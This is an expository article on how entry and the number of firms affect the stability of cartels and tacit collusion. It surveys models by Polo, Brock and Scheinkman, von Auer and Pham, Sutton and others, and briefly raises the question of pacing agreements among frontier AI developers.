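# Entry and the number of firms in colluding industries

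## Collusion, entry and why the number of firms is not fixed

Firms collude when, instead of competing, they act together to keep their price up or their output down. Firms that do this by agreement form a cartel. Its members sell less than they would under competition, which raises the price, and if they collude perfectly they earn as much in total as a monopolist, a single firm controlling the whole market. These high profits attract new firms, so the number of firms that must restrict output to keep the price up can grow.

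Collusion can be explicit or tacit. In an explicit cartel, the members communicate to set a price or divide up customers, and they often inspect one another's sales figures. The United States and the European Union outlaw nearly all such agreements between private firms. Tacit collusion needs no communication. Firms that meet repeatedly in the same market may each realize that a price cut would set off a price war, and so leave their prices unchanged. Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003), in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission, note that this may not be collusion in the legal sense. Economists still call it collusion because prices can end up close to what a cartel would have set. Both forms depend on the expectation of retaliation, and the same calculations apply to both.

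In *What Determines Cartel Success?*, a survey of empirical work, Levenstein and Suslow (2006) name coordination, cheating and entry as the three problems a cartel must solve. Members must agree on a price and on how much each will sell, which is hard when their costs differ and they disagree about what share is fair. Once they agree, each member can gain by cutting its price slightly and taking customers from the others, so the cartel needs a way to detect and punish cheating. A price war punishes cheating but hurts every member, and the successful cartels in the survey preferred to monitor their members closely, through joint sales agencies or regular reports to a third party. A cartel that solves these two problems makes the industry more attractive to outside firms, which are not bound by the agreement. Theorists have written mostly about cheating, but Levenstein and Suslow put entry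 and bargaining problems among the most frequent causes of cartel failure.

### Why more firms make collusion harder

Suppose n firms make an identical product at the same unit cost, and customers all buy from the cheapest firm. If the firms compete, the price falls to cost. If they collude, they all charge the monopoly price and split the monopoly profit of π per period equally, so each gets π/n. Any one firm could undercut the others by a cent, take every customer and earn almost all of π for one period. The others would then price at cost from the next period on, and the cheating firm would earn nothing more.

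Whether that is worth doing depends on how much the firm cares about later profit. The discount factor, δ, measures this. It is the value today of one unit of profit earned next period, a number between 0 and 1, and a patient firm's is close to 1. A firm that sticks to the collusive price earns π/n now, the equivalent of δπ/n next period, δ²π/n in the period after, and so on for ever. It will keep to the price if the sum is at least as large as the one-off gain from cheating:

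(π/n)(1 + δ + δ² + …) = π / [n(1 − δ)] ≥ π, and therefore δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

The size of the profit cancels out of the condition for collusion, so collusion is no easier to sustain in a more profitable market. The number of firms does matter, because each additional firm shrinks every member's share of the monopoly profit, while a firm that undercuts still takes the whole of it. Two firms need a discount factor (δ) of at least 0.5, five need 0.8 and ten need 0.9. The stability limit is the largest number of firms at which each gains at least as much by colluding as by undercutting, so n can be no larger than 1/(1 − δ). Up to that limit, as Polo explains in *Entry games and free entry equilibria*, the price can stay at the monopoly level, and beyond it the price drops to cost.

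This sudden collapse comes from the assumption that a one-cent price difference moves every customer. Polo also analyses the case where firms choose how much to produce and let the market set the price. A firm that cheats in this case cannot take the whole market, and the required discount factor rises more slowly with n. If there are too many firms to sustain the monopoly output, they can also settle on a somewhat larger output, which makes each of them less tempted to cheat. Collusion then weakens as firms enter instead of collapsing at a particular number. The table compares the two cases and gives the highest interest rate per period at which price-setting firms would still collude.

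| Number of firms | Lowest δ, firms set prices | Highest interest rate per period, firms set prices | Lowest δ, firms set quantities at the monopoly total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 100% | 0.53 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 50% | 0.57 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 25% | 0.64 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 11% | 0.75 |

The formula does little to limit the number of colluding firms when they react quickly. A "period" is the time a cheating firm has before its rivals respond. If they respond within a month and the interest rate is 1% a month, collusion is stable with up to 101 firms. If they take a year and the annual rate is 10%, the limit is 11. The formula is therefore a better guide to the direction of effects than to the actual number of firms, and much depends on how quickly firms find out what the others are doing. Ivaldi and colleagues give the example of the US government buying vaccines in bulk to undo collusion, which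 makes each contract more valuable and delays the next chance to punish a firm that undercuts. Polo mentions the informal argument that having more firms may also slow detection, because a larger membership takes longer to check, which lengthens the period and lowers the effective discount factor.

Levenstein and Suslow found many successful cartels in quite unconcentrated industries, though these almost always relied on an industry association to organise them.

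### When the number of firms responds to the profits

The analysis so far holds the number of firms, n, constant. Ivaldi and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that this number is endogenous, meaning that conditions in the industry determine it. Collusion can be one of those conditions. Suppose two firms with a discount factor of 0.6 raise their price from cost to the monopoly level. An outsider that could not have recovered its setup costs before may now be able to. If it enters, three firms must share the profit, and the minimum discount factor needed to sustain collusion rises from 0.5 to 0.67. Because the firms' discount factor is only 0.6, the collusion that attracted the third firm is no longer sustainable. Models of free entry address how many outsiders would enter and whether they would foresee this collapse.

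The prospect of entry can weaken collusion before any firm enters. Ivaldi and colleagues take two colluding firms and suppose that in each future period there is some probability, μ, that an outsider appears for that period and sells at cost. The discount factor needed to sustain collusion becomes 1/(2 − μ). With an even chance of entry that is 0.67, the same as if the cartel had a permanent third member. A firm that cheats is punished by losing its future collusive profits, and it has less to lose if entrants are likely to compete those profits away anyway.

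Allowing the number of firms to change can reverse a standard result. With a fixed number of firms, market growth makes collusion easier, because future profits are large compared with what a firm can gain by cheating today. For two firms in a market growing 10% a period, the discount factor needed to sustain collusion falls from 0.5 to about 0.45. Yet competition authorities have often treated growth as a hindrance to collusion. Ivaldi and colleagues suggest that this disagreement may arise because entry tends to be easier in growing markets. Growth may help colluding firms when patents or similar barriers keep outsiders away, but it may well hurt them when nothing prevents entry.

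Levenstein and Suslow raise the possibility that firms in industries that are easy to enter do not collude at all, because they expect to end up sharing the market with newcomers who are slow to leave. If that is right, the cartels that historians and prosecutors study come disproportionately from industries that were hard to enter, and a count of how often entry broke them up would understate the effect of entry on collusion.

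### What it costs to get in

Much of the theory of entry depends on the distinction between fixed and sunk costs. A fixed cost does not vary with how much a firm produces. A sunk cost is spending needed to enter that a firm cannot recover on leaving. The OECD's *Barriers to Entry* (2006), the record of a discussion among competition authorities, illustrates the difference with a university that puts a telescope in a dome on its roof. The cost of both is fixed, since neither depends on how often anyone uses the telescope. Then the city grows and its lights ruin the view. The university can move the telescope to another campus, so the telescope's cost is not sunk. Dismantling and moving the dome would cost more than building a new one, so the dome's cost is sunk unless someone finds another use for it.

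Fixed costs alone give little protection to firms that charge too much. An outsider could buy equipment, sell slightly below the inflated price, and resell the equipment when the incumbents, the firms already in the industry, cut their prices in response. Economists call this hit-and-run entry. Because it is possible in theory, Schmalensee (2004) argues in *Sunk Costs and Antitrust Barriers to Entry* that economies of scale do not by themselves let incumbents hold price above cost. Hit-and-run entry seems to be rare in practice, as the OECD observes, and one likely reason is that most entry involves some sunk cost.

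Sunk costs can deter entry because the incumbent has already paid them and the entrant has not. The incumbent cannot recover the money whatever price it sets, so in a price war it can rationally charge a price that covers only its other costs. The entrant will invest only if it expects a price high enough to recover its sunk costs too. An incumbent willing to price below that level can therefore deter an equally efficient firm. It might not price that low after entry, though, because a price war would reduce its own profit as well.

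An entry barrier is anything that lets incumbents earn high profits without attracting new firms. This is in substance the definition that the economist Joe Bain proposed in the 1950s. His main rival, George Stigler, counted only costs that entrants must bear and incumbents do not. On Stigler's definition, even a huge sunk cost is no barrier if the incumbents once paid it too. Schmalensee shows that this definition can mislead about how much entry to expect. In his example, a monopolist faces many potential entrants, each of which must sink a sum to enter. The number that enter depends only on that sum, not on what the monopolist paid in the past. There can therefore be no barrier on Stigler's definition even when no firm will ever challenge the monopolist. Bain's definition is more useful for judging whether collusive profits will attract firms.

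Bain's definition can miss a barrier. Suppose a city requires every taxi to carry a licence and issues fewer licences than there would otherwise be taxis. If the first drivers got their licences free, they earn high profits and nobody can join them, as Bain describes. But if the city sells the licences at the market price, that price absorbs the profit. The number of taxis is still capped, yet there is no barrier under either Bain's definition or Stigler's. Modest profits are thus poor evidence that an industry is open to entry. A barrier can also matter without being permanent. Competition agencies commonly ask whether newcomers could restore competition within about two years, and a cartel that expects four years without entry has a good deal to gain.

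Free entry means that firms keep entering until one more would not recover its entry cost, not that entry costs nothing. Anyone can open a food stall on a busy square by buying a cart and paying for a pitch, and stalls will keep opening until the next one could not earn back that outlay. If the stallholders all agreed to raise the price of lunch, more stalls would soon open.

### Barriers from technology, incumbents and governments

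Some barriers to entry arise from the product or how it is made. The OECD calls these barriers structural and includes economies of scale and network effects among them. A small entrant is at a disadvantage where one very large plant is the cheapest way to make a product, or where customers want whatever most others already use, even if incumbents do nothing to keep it out. Incumbents cannot easily remove these barriers, but a change in technology can lower them unexpectedly.

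Incumbents create other barriers themselves, which the OECD calls strategic. Firms may tie up suppliers or distributors with exclusive contracts. They may hold the price below what they could get, so that entry looks unprofitable, though a cartel that does this gives up part of the profit it was formed to earn. They may also build more capacity than they need, which makes the threat of a price war believable because they could quickly flood the market. Levenstein and Suslow identify excess capacity as the only form of entry deterrence by cartels that theorists had examined in any depth. Deterring rivals is often hard to distinguish from simply competing. Heavy advertising, for example, informs customers but also obliges any newcomer to advertise as heavily.

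Governments create the remaining barriers to entry through licences, patents, territorial restrictions and safety standards. Incumbents sometimes lobby for these rules, or use complicated ones as grounds for suing entrants. Some of the rules are still justified, and the OECD gives the example of hauling nuclear waste, where few people would want entry to be easy. A legal barrier is attractive to colluding firms because the state enforces it, but the state can also withdraw it. The different kinds of barrier also reinforce one another. A long licensing procedure is a nuisance to a firm with little at stake, but it may deter one that must sink a large sum before it can apply.

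### The question for AI developers

A pacing agreement is a commitment among AI developers to slow the growth of capabilities. Proposals made in 2026 have brought the idea into public debate, and frontier developers might one day make such an agreement. A frontier developer is one whose best model is at or near the most capable available, and any count of these developers has to state how near. Cartel members restrain themselves to earn more, while developers who slowed down would do it to limit the dangers of the technology, whatever the effect on their earnings. A firm behind the frontier would still weigh the cost of catching up against what it could earn once it did, and a pause at the frontier might change both. If the leading developers held back, would other firms reach the frontier more easily, so that more and more firms had to keep to the agreement for it to work?

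## Models of how many firms enter a colluding industry

Polo explains that economists model entry into an industry in two ways. They either let firms enter before anyone sets a price, or let incumbents move first and try to deter newcomers. Studying price wars against entrants requires a model in which incumbents move first. To find how many firms an industry can hold in the long run, economists usually put entry first, so that the answer depends on costs and demand instead of threats.

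### A simple model

The following model is an illustration and is not taken from a published paper. It adds an entry decision to the earlier case, in which price-setting firms with equal costs split the monopoly profit equally and earn no profit after the period in which one of them undercuts. The industry's monopoly profit is Π per period, and each firm pays a sunk cost K to enter.

Each of n colluding firms then expects profits worth Π/[n(1 − δ)], where δ is the discount factor. Outsiders keep entering as long as that is more than K, so entry stops when

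Π/[n(1 − δ)] = K, and therefore n = Π/[K(1 − δ)].

The number of entrants is Π/K times the stability limit of 1/(1 − δ), so it stays within the limit only if the entry cost K is at least Π, the whole industry's profit in one period.

If Π = 100 and δ = 0.9, the industry's profits have a present value of 1,000 and the stability limit is 10 firms. If entry costs 200, five firms enter. Each earns 20 a period, which has a present value of 200, just enough to cover the entry cost, and five firms can easily keep colluding. If entry costs 50, the monopoly profit would cover the entry costs of 20 firms, but 20 firms cannot collude.

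The discount factor drops out of the condition because greater patience makes future profits worth more, which attracts more firms, and raises the stability limit in the same proportion. The time firms take to respond to a price cut does not cancel out. Suppose the industry earns 100 a year and entry costs 50. If firms take a year to respond, Π is 100, which is more than K, and too many firms want to enter. If they take a month, Π is only about 8, and about 19 firms would enter, well below the stability limit of 114. Free entry therefore threatens collusion mainly where entry costs little or firms are slow to detect price cuts.

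Even when collusion survives, the firms in this model gain nothing from it. Five firms that each spend 200 to enter spend 1,000 in total, which is the full value of the monopoly profit. Customers pay the monopoly price, and the extra money they pay goes toward setting up more firms than the industry needs.

### How entry can stop by itself

Outsiders that think ahead would not all enter when K is 50. Suppose ten firms are already in. Each earns 10 a period, which is worth 100, or twice what it paid to enter. Eleven firms need a discount factor of 0.91 to collude and theirs is 0.9, so if an eleventh firm enters, the price falls to cost and the entrant loses its 50. It stays out, and the ten incumbents each keep a surplus of 50, but only because another entrant would end the collusion. Entry is still free in the usual sense, because one more firm would not recover its entry cost.

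This argument holds only if outsiders foresee the collapse. An outsider that looks only at the incumbents' current profits will enter, and then all eleven firms earn nothing. Foresight may not be enough if many outsiders decide at the same time, since nobody tells them which ones should take the ten places. The argument also requires firms to have equal costs. A newcomer with lower costs than the incumbents might enter even though collusion would collapse, because it could still make money by selling just below their cost.

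The last assumption, that firms earn nothing once collusion breaks down, matters most. If firms instead choose quantities and demand is linear, each still earns 4Π/(n + 1)² when they compete. With Π = 100, δ = 0.9 and K = 50, seven firms could cover their entry costs without colluding. More firms can also sustain collusion when they choose quantities. By Polo's formula, the lowest discount factor that sustains the monopoly output is (n + 1)²/(n² + 6n + 1), so up to 33 firms can collude at δ = 0.9. All 20 firms that want to enter can then do so, and the surplus disappears.

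The outcome also depends on what entrants expect. The table shows the results when K is 50.

| How firms behave | Firms that enter | Value of each firm's profits, less K |
|---|---|---|
| Set prices and collude; outsiders foresee the collapse | 10 | 50 |
| Set quantities; entrants expect to share in the collusion | 20 | 0 |
| Set quantities; entrants expect competition, but firms then collude | 7 | 93 |
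| Set quantities and compete throughout | 7 | 12.5 |

Macleod, Norman and Thisse (1987), in *Competition, Tacit Collusion and Free Entry*, developed a full model in which firms enter expecting competition and then collude. The firms are spread over a territory, so each has some nearby customers whom distant rivals cannot easily serve. Firms enter until one more could not cover its costs if everyone competed on price. Those that entered then choose a collusive price. The paper shows that no firm would want to depart from this plan at either stage, and that the firms earn excess profits in the long run despite free entry.

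These profits last only if outsiders expect their entry to bring competition. An outsider that knows the incumbents would rather let it share in the collusive price has a reason to enter. In the quantity-setting example, the number of firms would then climb from seven towards 20. James Friedman, whose 1971 article pioneered the treatment of collusion as a repeated game, later studied free entry in Friedman and Thisse (1994), *Sustainable collusion in oligopoly with free entry*. Several later papers on collusion in growing markets, where growth draws in new firms, cite the 1994 article.

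### When new firms make a price war more frightening

In the simple model, any firm can serve the whole market. In *Price-Setting Supergames with Capacity Constraints*, a University of Wisconsin working paper, Brock and Scheinkman (1981) limit each firm's capacity. A new firm still reduces each firm's share of the profit, but it also adds capacity, which makes a price war more destructive and so gives every firm a stronger reason to avoid one.

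Suppose each firm can make a tenth of the output that a monopolist would sell. Ten firms at full capacity then produce the monopoly output, so they don't need to restrict output. Eleven firms have slightly too much capacity. If their collusion broke down, they would all run at full capacity and the price would hardly fall, so the threat of a price war does little to stop cheating. With 20 firms, a price war would push the price to cost or close to it. Brock and Scheinkman's formulas, which assume linear demand, give these values for the lowest discount factor at which firms can sustain the monopoly price.

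| Number of firms | Total capacity, as a multiple of monopoly output | Lowest δ, limited capacity | Lowest δ, unlimited capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 1.1 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| 12 | 1.2 | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| 15 | 1.5 | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| 20 | 2 | 0.51 | 0.95 |
| 50 | 5 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.99 |

Collusion gets easier as the industry grows from 11 firms to 20, and harder after that. When there are many firms, the limit on collusion is the industry's total capacity instead of the number of firms. The monopoly price holds as long as that capacity is no more than 1/(1 − δ) times the monopoly output, or ten times when δ is 0.9. The 20 firms that want to enter when K is 50 could therefore all collude, provided each could supply no more than half of the monopoly output.

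Going past this limit does not cause a sudden collapse either. The firms settle on a lower price, the highest at which none of them gains by cheating, and this price falls gradually as more firms enter. Because the prospect of a collapse does not deter them, firms keep entering until their combined profit only just covers their set-up costs. The self-limiting entry of the simple model thus depends on each firm having enough capacity to supply the whole market.

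Brock and Scheinkman give the example of doctors who tacitly collude on fees but cannot stop colleagues from moving to their city. They assume it costs less to practise in Los Angeles than in Chicago because of Chicago's weather. More doctors settle in Los Angeles, and they have more idle time. A price war there would be ruinous, so fees can stay higher than in Chicago despite the larger number of doctors.

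In their model, subsidising entry therefore never raises welfare, and taxing entry may. They measure welfare as the gains to customers and firms together, less the cost of setting firms up. When capacity is fairly scarce, a subsidy brings in firms whose extra capacity helps the industry hold a higher price. When the price is already at the monopoly level, new firms only divide up the same sales. When there are so many firms that the price is falling, a new firm lowers it further, but most of its capacity sits idle and the extra output is worth less than the cost of setting the firm up.

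Brock and Scheinkman prove this only for straight-line demand, and they decline to recommend restrictions on entry because their model leaves out so much. They also assume that firms always find the most profitable price they can sustain, a choice they admit is arbitrary. Most importantly, every newcomer in their model joins the collusion. This is largely why entry looks wasteful, so we can learn little from the result about industries where newcomers compete.

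### Newcomers that stay outside the cartel

Newcomers have good reason to stay out of a cartel, because an outsider gets the high price without restricting its own output. In *Imperfect Collusion On Surveilled Markets With Free Entry*, von Auer and Pham (2023) let each firm decide first whether to enter the industry and then whether to join the cartel. The cartel chooses its output, and the outsiders choose theirs in response. The parameter λ measures how well the members coordinate, from 0, where they compete the price down to cost, to 1, where they act as a single firm.

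Von Auer and Pham choose units in which output would be 1 under perfect competition and 0.5 under monopoly. In their main example, λ is 0.4 and each firm has a fixed cost of 0.002. With nine firms, all nine join the cartel and output is 0.714. A tenth firm can do better by staying outside the cartel. Collusion continues after it enters, and more firms enter until there are 22, with 17 in the cartel. Output rises to 0.952, and the gap between price and cost shrinks by five-sixths. A cartel member's profit before fixed costs falls by more than 90%, to almost exactly its fixed cost. If a twenty-third firm entered, the members would make a loss.

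In von Auer and Pham's model, the price depends on the number of outsiders but not on the number of cartel members. The cartel's total output is the same however many members it has, so a newcomer that joins only reduces each member's share of the profit. This is because the model holds λ constant, so seventeen members coordinate as well as nine. In the simple model, every additional firm makes collusion harder to sustain. Von Auer and Pham do not derive λ from the threat of punishment, so their model can show how entry reduces a cartel's profits but not when it would end the agreement.

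Their model also has a case in which entry stops early. When λ is about 0.14, 28 firms form a cartel that includes the whole industry, and each earns a profit before fixed costs of nearly twice its fixed cost. If one more firm entered, some firm would gain by leaving the cartel and competing from outside. The remaining members' profits before fixed costs would then halve, to just below their fixed costs. According to von Auer and Pham, a twenty-ninth firm foresees this and stays out, which protects the incumbents' profits, as in the simple model. The reasoning is weaker here because, by the model's formulas, the firm outside the cartel would earn a healthy profit. A newcomer that intended to be that firm would have no reason to stay out.

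Von Auer and Pham conclude that keeping markets open does far more good than obstructing or punishing cartels. In their model, poorer coordination can even raise the price, because it lowers outsiders' profits and some of them join the cartel. But their measure of welfare leaves out firms' fixed costs, where Brock and Scheinkman found the waste. In the example above, going from nine firms to 22 raises welfare by 0.040 on their measure. The 13 extra firms have total fixed costs of 0.026, so counting those costs removes about two-thirds of the gain. Entry still does some good, unlike in Brock and Scheinkman's model, because some of the new firms stay outside the cartel and compete.

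All these firms have the same costs. *Endogenous Cartel Formation with Free Market Entry and Firm Heterogeneity* (Zhao, 2016), a preliminary conference paper, lets costs differ between firms. A firm pays to enter and only then learns its production costs. The cartel divides its output among members in proportion to their capacity, so members build more capacity than they use. Firms of intermediate efficiency form the cartel. The most efficient firms stay out because they would have the most idle capacity, and the least efficient stay out because they could not win a large enough share of the output.

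Halving the entry cost in Zhao's simulation raises the average number of cartel members from 2.08 to 2.35 and of outsiders from 1.98 to 2.15, and lowers the price by about 2%. The total number of firms rises by only about 11%, whereas it doubles in the simple model, partly because tougher competition forces out the less efficient firms. The simulation uses a single set of assumed values, so the size of the effect could be quite different in a real industry.

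### Colluding on price and competing on everything else

Firms that agree on a price may still compete for customers in other ways. Steen and Sørgard (2009), in *Semicollusion*, survey cases in which firms collude on one thing and compete on another. Price is often the easiest thing to collude on, because firms can see one another's prices and change their own quickly. They cannot respond as quickly to a new factory or a secret research project.

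The German coal industry set up a legal cartel in 1919 and gave each member a production quota in proportion to its capacity. Members built more capacity to win larger quotas, and the industry ended up with about 25% more than it needed even at the peak of the boom. Norway's three cement producers also shared their home market in proportion to capacity. They expanded so much in the 1960s that they had to export cement at prices that did not cover the cost of the plants. Steen and Sørgard report a later estimate that by the end the cartel left the country worse off than ordinary competition among the three would have. When the producers merged into a monopoly in 1968, domestic buyers paid more, but the producers stopped competing to build capacity, which saved more than the buyers lost.

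In one model in the survey, firms hold the price at the monopoly level and divide sales in proportion to capacity, so building capacity amounts to bidding for a share of the monopoly profit. The formulas imply that n firms spend a fraction (n − 1)/n of that profit on capacity, which is half for two firms and three-quarters for four. Adding this capacity race to the simple model reduces what each firm keeps per period from Π/n to Π/n². With Π = 100 and δ = 0.9, an entry cost of 50 now attracts four firms instead of 20, and an entry cost of 200 attracts two instead of five. At the lower entry cost, the race keeps the number of firms within the limit of ten for stable collusion by using up profit that would otherwise attract more firms.

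Firms can even lose by colluding on price alone. Steen and Sørgard take four firms and a capacity cost of 0.23 per unit, in units where the highest price anyone would pay is 1. Each firm then earns about a third less by colluding on price alone than by competing on both price and capacity, so some firms should leave. Steen and Sørgard calculate that two of the four would have to leave before the industry had less capacity than under competition, and they consider this unlikely. The formulas support this, because if set-up costs allow exactly four competing firms to survive, only one leaves when the firms start colluding on price, and the remaining three still have about 18% more capacity than the four had under competition.

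The survey's evidence on other kinds of rivalry is thinner. One study found that firms fined by the European Commission for price-fixing between 1983 and 2004 spent significantly more on research during their cartel years. Another examined 12 Japanese export cartels that had fixed minimum prices. Only four did well, and three of those had also agreed to limit quantities.

### Why a growing market may not gain firms

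Rivalry in advertising or research can also determine how many firms an industry will ever have. The economist John Sutton developed this argument in two books (1991 and 1998). Some sunk costs, such as the cost of the smallest efficient plant, depend only on technology, while others are endogenous, meaning that firms raise them by competing on quality, research or advertising.

When the plant is the only sunk cost, a larger market has room for more firms. A market four times as large has room for roughly twice as many firms if they compete by setting quantities, and four times as many if they collude and share the monopoly profit, as long as the collusion lasts. When sunk costs are endogenous, the number of firms may not grow with the market. A given market share is worth more in a larger market, so firms spend more to win it. A newcomer must match that spending to attract customers, so the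 cost of entry rises with the profit a firm can expect from entering.

A formula that Steen and Sørgard take from Schmalensee makes it possible to work this out. A firm's profit is

(P − C) × S × Aᵉ/ΣAᵉ − A − σ,

where P − C is the gap between price and unit cost, S is the size of the market, A is the firm's advertising and σ is a fixed set-up cost. The fraction is the firm's share of all sales, and ΣAᵉ adds up Aᵉ over all the firms. The exponent e measures how strongly customers respond to advertising. If n identical firms each choose the most profitable level of A, each is left with

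(P − C) × S × [n − e(n − 1)]/n² − σ.

When e is greater than 1, the term in square brackets falls to zero at n = e/(e − 1), so the number of firms cannot reach e/(e − 1), however large the market is. The table shows how many firms enter when P − C stays fixed, as it would if the firms colluded on price.

| (P − C) × S, as a multiple of set-up cost | Advertising has no effect (e = 0) | Moderate effect (e = 0.5) | Strong effect (e = 1.25) |
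|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| 100 | 100 | 50 | 4 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 500 | 4 |

With a strong response to advertising, a market ten times as large still has only four firms. They spend about 94% of their margin on advertising, and a fifth firm would have to spend so much that it would have nothing left to cover its set-up cost. The number of firms is capped only if e is greater than 1, meaning that a firm that doubles its advertising more than doubles its pull on customers relative to its rivals. If advertising or research is less effective than that, the number of firms keeps growing with the market.

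Sutton's approach also implies that an industry may have few firms because price competition is tough, although people often take a small number of firms as a sign that competition is weak. Firms enter only if they expect to recover their sunk costs, and tough price competition leaves less profit to recover them from. In Polo's example, firms sell slightly different versions of a product and each earns S/(γn³), where γ is higher the more readily customers switch between versions. If γ rises eightfold, half as many firms can cover the same entry cost. Successful collusion on price raises margins and so supports more firms. Ending it should therefore drive some of them out, which economists could test after Britain outlawed price agreements in the 1950s.

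The prediction is less certain where firms also compete on advertising or research. Steen and Sørgard knew of only one study of semicollusion with free entry, a 2000 paper in which George Symeonidis built on Sutton's models. When price competition gets tougher in his model, firms earn less on each sale but also spend less on advertising and research. Profits and the number of firms can therefore rise or fall. In his simulations, the industry's total spending on advertising and research falls, though he admits that this might depend on the equations he chose.

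### When more firms make collusion more attractive

Collusion raises profits by a larger percentage when an industry has more firms, because those firms earn so little when they compete. Coleff and Rubbini (2025) build an argument on this point in *On Collusion and the Number of Firms*, a draft they label preliminary and incomplete. In their example, firms set quantities and a monopolist would earn $36. Two competing firms earn $16 each and would earn $18 each by colluding, a gain of 12.5%. Eleven competing firms earn $1 each and would earn $3.27, a gain of 227%. The dollar gain per firm is largest with about four firms, but the percentage gain keeps rising as firms are added.

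Coleff and Rubbini find the same pattern when firms sell differentiated products, although the peak in dollars can come at fewer than three firms. The pattern does not hold in the simple model with identical products, where competing firms earn nothing and a firm's gain from colluding is just its share of the monopoly profit. Coleff and Rubbini accept that a larger group needs more patience to sustain the monopoly outcome, but argue that impatient firms can settle for a less ambitious agreement, which may still be worth more to five firms than to two.

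Coleff and Rubbini treat the number of firms as given, but their argument bears on free entry. In the earlier example with an entry cost of 50, seven quantity-setting firms enter an industry without collusion and earn 6.25 each a period. Entry leaves them barely covering their costs, and they could more than double their profits by forming a cartel. Firms in an industry that is easy to enter can therefore have a strong motive to collude, even if the cartel would attract newcomers who soon compete the gains away. Coleff and Rubbini leave out the costs of coordination and monitoring, which probably rise with the number of firms, and they regard the balance between these costs and the motive to collude as an empirical question.

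## How colluding firms respond to an entrant, in theory and in experiments

When a cartel's high price attracts an outsider, the members' response affects how many others will follow. They can accommodate the entrant by admitting it to the cartel and giving it a share of the profit, or they can turn to predation, pricing low to drive it out. They can also keep the price down before anyone enters, which economists call limit pricing. Some cartels tolerate outsiders. Von Auer and Pham note that illegal cartels usually face competition from a few firms that never joined.

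### Sharing the profit or fighting for it

In the earlier simple model, price-setting firms share a monopoly profit of 100 a period and have a discount factor of 0.9. Two colluding incumbents each expect profits with a present value of 500, which falls to 333 if they admit a third firm as an equal partner. If they instead price at cost until the entrant leaves, they earn nothing during the price war and then go back to 50 each a period. The present value of each incumbent's profits is then 364 if the war lasts three periods and 328 if it lasts four. Fighting is therefore more profitable than admitting the entrant only if the entrant gives up within three periods.

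Larger cartels have less reason to fight an entrant, up to the stability limit, which is ten firms here. With five incumbents, admitting a sixth firm lowers the value of each member's profits from 200 to 167, and only a war of a single period would cost less than that. An eleventh member would end the collusion, so ten incumbents gain nothing by admitting it and would be better off fighting a war of any length that drove it out.

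The entrant may stay, however, because it cannot recover its entry cost by leaving. If it is as efficient as the incumbents, it loses nothing by staying while the price equals cost, unless it has other bills to pay and runs out of money. The incumbents would do better if the prospect of a price war deterred the firm from entering.

Joseph Harrington's 1989 article studies predation when entry is almost free. As Vasconcelos (2008) summarises it in *Sustaining Collusion in Growing Markets*, the incumbents make entry unprofitable with the kind of severe punishment that would deter a cartel member from cheating, and can then keep the whole monopoly profit. Even a small entry cost is enough to keep out a firm that expects to earn nothing.

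The threat of a price war against an entrant is credible in the sense that no incumbent would gain by abandoning the war alone, because a firm that raises its price while every other firm prices at cost sells nothing. But the incumbents would gain as a group by ending the war and sharing the market. Correia-da-Silva, Pinho and Vasconcelos (2014), in *How Should Cartels React to Entry Triggered by Demand Growth?*, point out that an outsider who expects this will enter. Deterrence therefore depends on whether the incumbents can commit to a war that none of them will want once the entrant has arrived.

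Vasconcelos gives three reasons to expect incumbents to accommodate an entrant rather than fight it. Incumbents typically accommodate entrants in growing markets. Where collusion is illegal, an entrant facing a price war can report the cartel to the authorities, and has reason to, because it would earn more under ordinary competition. And in many industries the incumbents cannot stop entry, so they may prefer to renegotiate. But he also quotes the economist Massimo Motta, who argues that admitting one firm encourages others to enter until there are too many to collude. Incumbents that expect many entrants therefore have more reason to fight the first one.

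### Keeping the price down in advance

Limit pricing avoids the cost of a price war, but the colluding firms give up profit in every period. Suppose entry costs 200 in the same example, and the two incumbents hold the price at a level where the whole industry earns just under 60 a period. A third firm with an equal share would earn slightly less than 20 a period, which is worth less than the cost of entry, so it stays out. Each incumbent keeps profits worth almost 300. That is less than the 333 it would have if it admitted one firm and kept the monopoly price, but more than the 200 it would have if firms kept entering until there were five.

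This works only if the outsider believes the price would stay low after it entered. Once a third firm had paid its 200, all three would earn more by moving to the monopoly price, and an outsider that foresaw this would enter. Low prices may still deter entry if outsiders do not know the incumbents' costs, since they may take a low price as a sign that those costs are low. A survey of game theory in industrial economics by Bagwell and a co-author accordingly groups limit pricing and predation among the theories in which firms have different information.

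In *Entry, collusion, and capacity constraints*, Mason considers an incumbent that commits to an output before an outsider decides whether to pay a sunk cost and enter. The more the incumbent produces, the lower the price the entrant will receive. Mason asks when the incumbent would rather let the entrant in and then collude with it.

A simplified two-period version illustrates the choice. Demand is linear, production is free, the monopoly profit is 100 a period, and profit in the second period is worth half as much as profit in the first. The entrant's sunk cost is 22.7. To keep it out, the incumbent must produce so much in the first period that the price falls to about a seventh of the monopoly price. It then has the market to itself in the second period. The incumbent's three options are worth the following:

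| Incumbent's choice | First-period profit | Second-period profit | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the entrant out | 26 | 100 | 76 |
| Let it in, then compete | 50 | 44 | 72 |
| Let it in, then collude | 50 | 56 | 78 |

The last row assumes that the incumbent gives the entrant only what it would have earned by competing and keeps the rest of the monopoly profit. An incumbent that expected competition would keep the entrant out, while one that expected to collude would let it in. Mason proves that this happens over a range of sunk costs, which is narrow in the simplified version, from about 22.6 to 22.8. Above that range, deterrence is cheap enough to be worthwhile even for an incumbent that expects to collude, and below it the incumbent lets the entrant in either way.

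The two-period example also understates the cost of deterring entry in an industry that lasts longer, where, as Mason notes, the incumbent would have to keep its output high in every period.

### Timing entry in a growing market

In a growing market, an outsider that cannot recover its entry cost today may be able to do so later. This issue arose in a European merger case. In 1999 the European Commission blocked the merger of two British tour operators, Airtours and First Choice, because it expected the merged firm and two rivals to dominate the market jointly. A European court overturned the decision in 2002, partly because it found the market was growing strongly and small or foreign operators could enter if the large ones held back supply.

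Vasconcelos models two incumbents and one potential entrant that choose quantities in a market growing at a constant rate. The incumbents admit the entrant as an equal partner when it arrives. If any firm cheats, all of them compete from then on.

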